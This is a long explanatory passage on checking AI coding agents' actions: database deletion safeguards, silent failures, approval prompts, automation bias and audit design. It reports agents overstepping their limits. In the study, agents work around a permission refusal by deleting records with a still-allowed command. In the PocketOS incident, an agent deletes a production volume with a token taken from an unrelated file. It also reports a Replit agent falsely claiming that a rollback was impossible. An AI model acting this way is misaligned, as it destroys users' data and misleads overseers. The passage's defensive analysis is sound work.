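A command may also do something other than what the agent intended. Kaya and colleagues had small models work on test databases that held both production data and staging data (kept separately for testing). In one system, Valkey, the command FLUSHDB empties whichever numbered database the connection is using. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear staging emptied production instead.

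### Six last checks

Before an action that could do serious harm, it makes sense to:

1. Re-read the current state.
2. Confirm the identity of the target.
3. Do a dry run, which shows what the command would change without changing it.
4. Confirm that a backup exists and that someone has restored it.
5. Check that the agent has permission for this particular action.
6. Choose a reversible step if one will do.

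Code can enforce part of this. *Soteria* (2026) includes rules that an agent must read an order before updating it, and that every database deletion must have a WHERE clause, which limits it to certain records. These rules don't ensure that the clause selects the right records or that the order hasn't changed since the agent read it. Putting the expected state in the command itself is safer. "Mark order 42 as shipped if its status is still 'packed'" changes nothing if a colleague has just cancelled the order.

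For a deletion, the simplest dry run is a search with the same conditions. If the engineer expects 300 records and the search returns 40,000, something is wrong. But the dry run must be harmless. Some engineers try a deletion inside a transaction, a group of database commands that they can cancel together. When Kaya and colleagues deleted a table this way and then cancelled, the table came back on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL or MariaDB.

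In the same study, the researchers used a script to run a set of standard mistakes on four database systems, with and without backups. Without a backup, 68 of 80 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did. The researchers made each backup before the mistake and added no new data in between, so the result confirms that the recommended backup methods work but doesn't show that an older backup would be complete. Backups also need to be stored where the agent won't delete them. When told to remove everything except five named tables, agents destroyed protected data, usually the backup copy of the orders, in more than 80% of trials on three of the systems.

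Limiting an agent's permissions helps only if the limits cover the harmful action. No guard in the study stopped a clean-up meant for staging that someone had pointed at production, because the agent's account could delete records in both. Agents also found ways around refusals. When asked to free disk space, the agent had a restricted account that couldn't empty or remove a whole table. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, it then deleted records from that table with a command it was still allowed to use. The models were small, so leading agents may behave differently, but a refusal should probably stop the attempt until a person reviews it.

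Reversible steps protect against mistakes that pass every other check. Agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra with its default settings, and the researchers recovered the records every time because Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. However, they attempted the recovery within seconds. ClickHouse, another database, allows 480 seconds by default to undo the removal of a table, which is too short if someone notices the mistake the next morning. Renaming a table or detaching a disk leaves much more time.

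### Silent failures in commands and edits

These checks matter most when a mistake would raise no error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied such mistakes by fixing the correct effect of each action before running it. Every action then has one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** the action has the intended effect.
- **Clean failure:** the action doesn't take effect, and the agent receives an error it can respond to.
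- **Silent failure:** the action takes effect in the wrong way or the wrong place, and no error appears.

Althoubi tested a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that agents use to run programs. The checker is ordinary code that checks whether a command follows the shell's grammar, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program's help text lists the options used. After reading a program's help text once, the checker takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command. Althoubi ran it on 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones.

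| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program name | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program name and syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| Program name, syntax and options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but abstaining on one ambiguous form of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every false alarm came from a genuine option that the checker failed to find in the help text. The syntax and program-name checks raised none because they use the shell's own parser and the computer's own list of programs. They caught exactly half of the invalid commands because Althoubi had given half of them errors of those two kinds. The share would be different for a real agent. Similarly, abstaining appears to have no downside in the table because none of the planted errors took the ambiguous form.

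Four in five test commands were invalid. If only 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, about five in six of the full checker's alarms would be false. It therefore seems wise to follow Althoubi's proposed design, which blocks a command only for bad syntax or a missing program and warns the agent about a doubtful option.

The other experiment was on code edits. An agent has to specify where an edit goes, but the file may have changed since the agent read it. Althoubi simulated such changes for 640 edits to 224 Python files by altering the indentation or by adding or removing lines above the target.

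| How the edit specifies its place | Correct edits after the change | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

All four methods worked perfectly on unchanged files. But once a file had shifted by a single line, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrote the wrong lines, and the edit was reported as successful. Line-number edits corrupted 99.1% of these files. Exact matching usually failed too, but without corrupting the file, so the agent could reread it and retry. The rows combine somewhat different changes, but that can't explain so large a gap in corruption.

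Exact matching is this safe only if the program makes no edit when the quoted code appears more than once. When Althoubi had it use the first match instead, 2.0% of edits failed silently. Specifying a function by name was also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of those edits replaced a different function with the same name. Approximate matching became dangerous when one edit changed several places, and 39% of those edits failed silently.

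Althoubi's fix, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next candidate. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials. Because it is so strict, it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

The errors in both experiments were artificial. Althoubi also tried 51 commands and edits from a Claude model, and all were valid, so the results don't show how often real agents make these mistakes. More fundamentally, the checks test whether an action is valid as written, not whether it is wise. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent needs disk space and deletes a folder called "active". The agent assumes from the name that the folder holds backups still being prepared, but it holds the only restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has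 permission to run it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The command that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 was also valid. Most public information about the case comes from an account by the company's founder, Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't work. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived at car rental firms to find their bookings missing.

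Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and says that Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gives full access, saying that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the request the agent used took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to such requests. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane and Railway but has no response from Cursor's developer, Anysphere, so Crane's criticism of Cursor's safeguards gives only one side.

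The main unchecked premise was that production didn't depend on the volume, but the deletion also relied on several others. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Premise | Check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Production doesn't use the volume | Look up its environment and the services attached to it | Seconds |
| The backups would survive | Read Railway's page on backups, then restore one elsewhere | Minutes to read, perhaps hours to restore |
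| The token was meant for this task | Ask its owner | A few minutes' wait |
| The user wanted a volume deleted | Ask the user | A few minutes' wait |
| Someone could undo the deletion | Use the dashboard instead | About a minute |

The lookup alone would probably have prevented the loss. Even the test restore would have taken much less time than the day Crane spent helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

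When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. This explanation, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause. The model wrote it after the deletion, with the outcome and the safety rules in its context, and might have produced much the same apology whatever the cause. A trace could show whether the agent had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation, but not whether it had "guessed". Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published the full trace, and the Futurism journalist Landymore notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own.

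Agents' statements after an accident can also be wrong. Kaya and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. To get better evidence of a cause, investigators could run the same model many times in a copy of the situation, change one detail at a time, such as whether the volume is labeled "production", and count the deletions.

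### Approval prompts

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a person typing the volume's name. But a confirmation works only if the person reads it, and people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous actions at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

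Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

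Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and attributed 105 partly to inadequate user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

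A better prompt would name the environment, the number of records affected and whether anyone can undo the action. "Permanently delete the live booking database and its backups?" is much harder to approve by habit than a request that lists a volume's identifier. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the harness's own warning above the agent's description, because a model can write a reassuring reason for a dangerous command.

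Fewer prompts would probably help too. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request but reject 39% of plans. This is only weak evidence that they read plans more carefully, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that each click permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. It seems better to let code or a classifier handle routine actions and ask a person only about those that could cause a large or permanent loss.

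### The fifth claim in the upgrade plan

The plan ends, "The old volume can then be deleted." Two days after the upgrade, the agent proposes the command to delete it, and the engineer goes through the six checks.

The version 8 database should have stopped on Sunday night, but it is still running. A sales report read from it that morning, so the engineer switches the report to version 9 and shuts the old database down. The command identifies the disk as "orders-v8", but a disk in the test system has the same name, so the engineer replaces the name with the disk's unique identifier. The engineer also confirms that the last order on the disk dates from just before the upgrade.

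A dry run lists the disk and three snapshots that would disappear with it. One snapshot is the archive copy that the company's lawyer required. The engineer copies it to separate storage, restores it on another machine and opens it in version 8. A program then confirms that every order in the restored copy appears the same number of times in version 9.

The owner of the order data agrees that the company won't go back to version 8, but nobody needs the disk gone today. The engineer gives the agent a token that can detach this one disk and can't delete anything. In the list of claims, the agent's sentence becomes:

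*The old volume can be detached now. It can be deleted in 30 days if nothing has needed it by then, and if someone repeats the checks on that day.*

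## Human review and auditing the checks

In the upgrade example, two models disagreed about the record-keeping rules and a lawyer settled the question. The lawyer could take responsibility for the decision, which a model can't. People also know unwritten facts about a project, including its purpose.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests how much that knowledge can matter. In its experiments, AI tools reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. When recognising the bug required knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even with reviewers from three model families. Each test used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little.

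People are less useful for long mechanical searches. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One noted that an AI reviewer had found a problem in a paper's raw code, which a human reviewer wouldn't have opened.

### How well specialists check claims

In the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialties. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and full pay depended on passing them. The students were right on 60.8% of the tests.

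That figure isn't an error rate for ordinary claims, because the researchers had planted an error in 120 of the 143 test claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students got 56 wrong, and only 23 of the claims were sound, so most of their mistakes were probably accepting claims that contained errors.

The remedy was to have the specialist reconsider an answer whenever an AI checker disagreed with it. The checker judged the same claims and gave its reasons, and the specialist kept the answer with the better evidence. Over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

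In the first round, the AI checker alone was right on about 73% of the test claims, so the specialist and the checker together did better than either did alone.

| Before the dispute | Claims | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Specialists usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones. But reviewing only disagreements misses any error that both sides share, and the 16 claims in the last row stayed wrong in that round.

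Settling disputes also took less work than checking from scratch. The three rounds together took about a third of the specialists' time, and the initial check took the rest. However, the specialists saw the same claims several times and the checkers kept improving, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the dispute procedure.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the system didn't flag.

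A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
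|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures don't predict error rates with a real product.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found a smaller effect. Physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, all had first trained in evaluating a model's output, and the reviewers who scored their answers were blinded. Physicians scored 73.3% when three of the six cases had errors planted in the suggestions, and 84.9% when the suggestions were error-free. If the whole loss came from those three cases, accuracy on them fell by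 about 23 percentage points. Training didn't remove the bias, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it helped.

The design of a review can cause people to miss more errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's labels on tables of emissions data. Those who had to supply a correction for every label they rejected made fewer corrections and missed more errors, so it seems better to let reviewers flag a problem without having to fix it. The AI's accuracy on the first three tables did not affect how people treated the next seven, which is some evidence that an early run of correct answers does not always make people careless.

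*Trusting the Tool* reviews research in which people over-relied on AI less when they were asked to decide before seeing its answer. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

### How developers review AI code

People seem to be reviewing code less closely in software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public AI code from 224 organisations. As the share of proposed changes with signs of AI use rose to 17%, people reviewed a smaller share of all changes and wrote fewer comments per line. Review also declined for changes with no sign of AI use, so greater trust in AI-written code doesn't fully explain the trend. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems.

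Less review hasn't clearly led to more repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked what developers at one company did in the week after a change. After AI-written changes, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The developers did more work overall, but didn't spend a noticeably larger share of their effort on repairs. This evidence is weak because a later fix may concern unrelated code.

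Reviewers' expectations also affect what they look for. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 participants changed their criteria when the code was labeled as written by a model. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors and more problems of quality or consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI too much could therefore read carefully but look for the wrong kind of error.

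### When delegation saves time

Suppose a person needs H minutes to do a task, reviewing an agent's version takes R minutes, and that version is usable with probability w. If it isn't usable, the person does the task from scratch. Delegation then takes R + (1 − w)H minutes on average, which is less than H only when

w > R/H

If a person needs 400 minutes to do a task alone (H) and 100 minutes to review the agent's work (R), delegation saves time on average only when the work is usable more than 25% of the time. At 60%, delegation takes an average of 260 minutes and saves 140. Even if the work were always usable, the person would finish only four times as fast, because the review would still take 100 minutes.

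*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses the same calculation but adds the model's running time. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, so the threshold is about 27%.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speedup without review | Speedup with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
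| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

These models are old, and the calculation uses a strict standard, counting a version as usable only if graders preferred it to the expert's. When GPT-5's version lost, graders most often called it acceptable but weaker than the expert's. But even a perfect model would yield only a 3.7-fold gain unless review became faster.

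The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every unusable version. Let m be the share that the reviewer misses and D the minutes each miss costs later. The average total becomes

R + (1 − w)[(1 − m)H + mD]

and delegation saves time only when

w > 1 − (H − R) / [(1 − m)H + mD]

The table gives this threshold for H = 400 and R = 100.

| Cost of a missed error | Reviewer misses 5% | Misses 20% | Misses 50% |
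|---|---|---|---|
| 400 minutes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4,000 minutes | 48% | 73% | 86% |
| 40,000 minutes | 87% | 96% | 99% |

Timing the work doesn't reveal the errors a reviewer misses. Each missed error even makes delegation look faster, because the reviewer doesn't spend 400 minutes redoing the task. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore divides the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. If the average harm from each extra error, measured in time, exceeds the result, delegation isn't worthwhile.

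Lijo applies this method to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if each wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time. Unlike the formula above, this method counts people's own errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their accounting doesn't cover catastrophic mistakes, which graders saw in about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions.

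### How reviewers' skill changes the result

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer cares more about success.

In the main example, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. For a worker of medium speed who is poor at finding errors, checking isn't worth the effort. The best choice is to delegate without checking, which lowers the success rate to 65%. A worker of the same speed who is much better at checking would find about 58% of the AI's errors and redo those tasks, raising the success rate to 80%.

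In the model, a small difference in skill can change a worker's choice, even if the worker is fully rational and has no automation bias. The model also implies that a better AI can make some workers' results worse because they delegate too much to it. This argument is mathematical and not based on observing real workers, but it gives employers a reason to measure how well people find errors, since measuring speed alone would favour workers who never check.

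### Will human checking become the bottleneck?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human checking becomes the scarce resource as AI makes other work cheap. The cost of having an agent do a task falls with the cost of computing, but the cost of checking the work depends on experts' wages and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. Agents can therefore do a growing range of tasks that nobody can afford to check, and companies have reason to use agents for those tasks anyway if someone else bears the losses.

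Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of people who can check AI work to shrink too. Automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to recognise errors, and experts' corrections become training data for the systems that replace them. Companies will have to check samples instead of everything, and experts will work mainly where liability is high.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, replies that checking can be automated as well. Agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes to the team, whereas people faced with large amounts of plausible code will approve it without real scrutiny. In a shorter essay, Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". People would still handle high-risk changes, regulated code and requirements that no one has given to an agent.

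Catalini and colleagues agree with Monperrus that people can't check everything, and neither offers new measurements. They disagree mainly about AI checkers. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the author creates false confidence. Monperrus would use several different models, but leading models share errors, so this would help less than one might expect.

Monperrus seems right about claims that tests or proofs can settle, and Catalini and colleagues also treat proofs as easy to check. Writing down what a piece of code is for makes more claims testable, because a test can then check what only an insider knew before. The scarcity argument is stronger for decisions such as corporate strategy, where results may take years to appear and an agent can produce good short-term figures in the meantime.

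### Auditing the whole process

Every check lets some wrong claims through, including checks by people. To estimate how many, a team can audit the process:

1. Draw claims at random from many reports, including claims that passed.
2. Hide the earlier verdicts from the auditor.
3. Plant known errors, and remove them before anyone acts on the report.
4. Log every false acceptance and false alarm.
5. Repeat the audit when the model, its tools or the kind of work changes.

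Suppose a process passed 900 claims and rejected 100. An auditor checks 60 of the passed claims and finds three wrong, then checks 20 of the rejected claims and finds four right. Scaled up to all 1,000 claims, these results suggest about 45 false acceptances and 20 false alarms, so the process caught about 80 of 125 wrong claims. An audit of the rejected claims alone would have missed the 45 false acceptances. That figure is a rough estimate, since three errors in 60 are compatible with anything from about 10 to 125 wrong claims among the 900 passed.

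Auditors can disagree as well. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people judged 40 cases that an automatic check had passed and 20 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases, but the first agreed with the check on only 67% and the second on 63%. The second person's agreement with the check was no better than chance. Auditors therefore need written criteria and a way to settle disputes.

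An audit that finds no errors in 30 randomly chosen claims still allows an error rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. If a share p of claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 claims, this chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

| Random claims, all right | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
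| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, but errors cluster in some reports, so 30 claims from 30 reports are better evidence than 30 claims from three reports. It also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 60% of wrong claims, the true rate could be as high as 9.5% ÷ 0.6, or about 16%.

Planting errors lets researchers measure how many an auditor catches. In DeepFact, as in OverclaimBench, the researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they knew the right answers. They modelled the errors on real failures, such as a misattributed citation or a missing qualifier. The catch rate depends on the mix of errors, because some are much easier to find than others. When Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial figures, it caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but only 44% to 67% of other kinds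 of error.

An audit can also show that a check is unnecessary. The model that drafted Lijo's financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. At the costs Lijo set, a full review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. This result applies only to one model and one kind of brief.

### What a reviewer should receive

An agent's full report is a poor starting point for a reviewer. In a pilot for DeepFact, people concentrated well on the first several claims and then did worse as the session went on. Slight departures from their specialty also made them slower and less accurate. A reviewer should therefore get a short packet on matters they know well, containing:

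- the action that needs approval, its purpose and the possible loss
- the critical claims, with the most damaging possible error first
- the evidence for each claim, such as the quoted passage or test output
- what nobody has checked
- any disagreement between earlier checks

The agent's recommendation should come last, after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The research agents that Zimmer and colleagues describe keep a running report and a to-do list, which could supply much of the material for the review. Zimmer and colleagues still expect the researcher to review the work rigorously.

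The packet should state the agent's error rate only if a recent audit measured it. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer checked far fewer figures than when it was given the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. The test covered one model and 40 briefs. People may react differently, but an understated error rate could plausibly mislead them too.

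### The packet for the old volume

Thirty days after detaching the old volume, the engineer repeats the checks and prepares a packet for the owner of the order data. In it, the engineer asks for permission to delete the volume, which would save $50 a month, and warns that the deletion would be permanent.

| Critical claim | Evidence | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs the old volume | No program has tried to read it for 30 days | Jobs that run less than once a month |
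| Version 9 holds every order | A program matched all the orders with the archive copy | Anything on the disk other than orders |
| The archive copy works | The engineer restored it again today and opened it in version 8 | Whether it will still open in seven years |
| The rules allow the deletion | The lawyer's written decision | Nothing known |

The owner stops at the first row. Every January, the finance team runs a tax report that reads scanned invoices from the old disk. The agent had no record of this job, and the 30 days didn't include January. The owner refuses permission until the engineer has copied the invoices and the finance team has run the report without the old disk.
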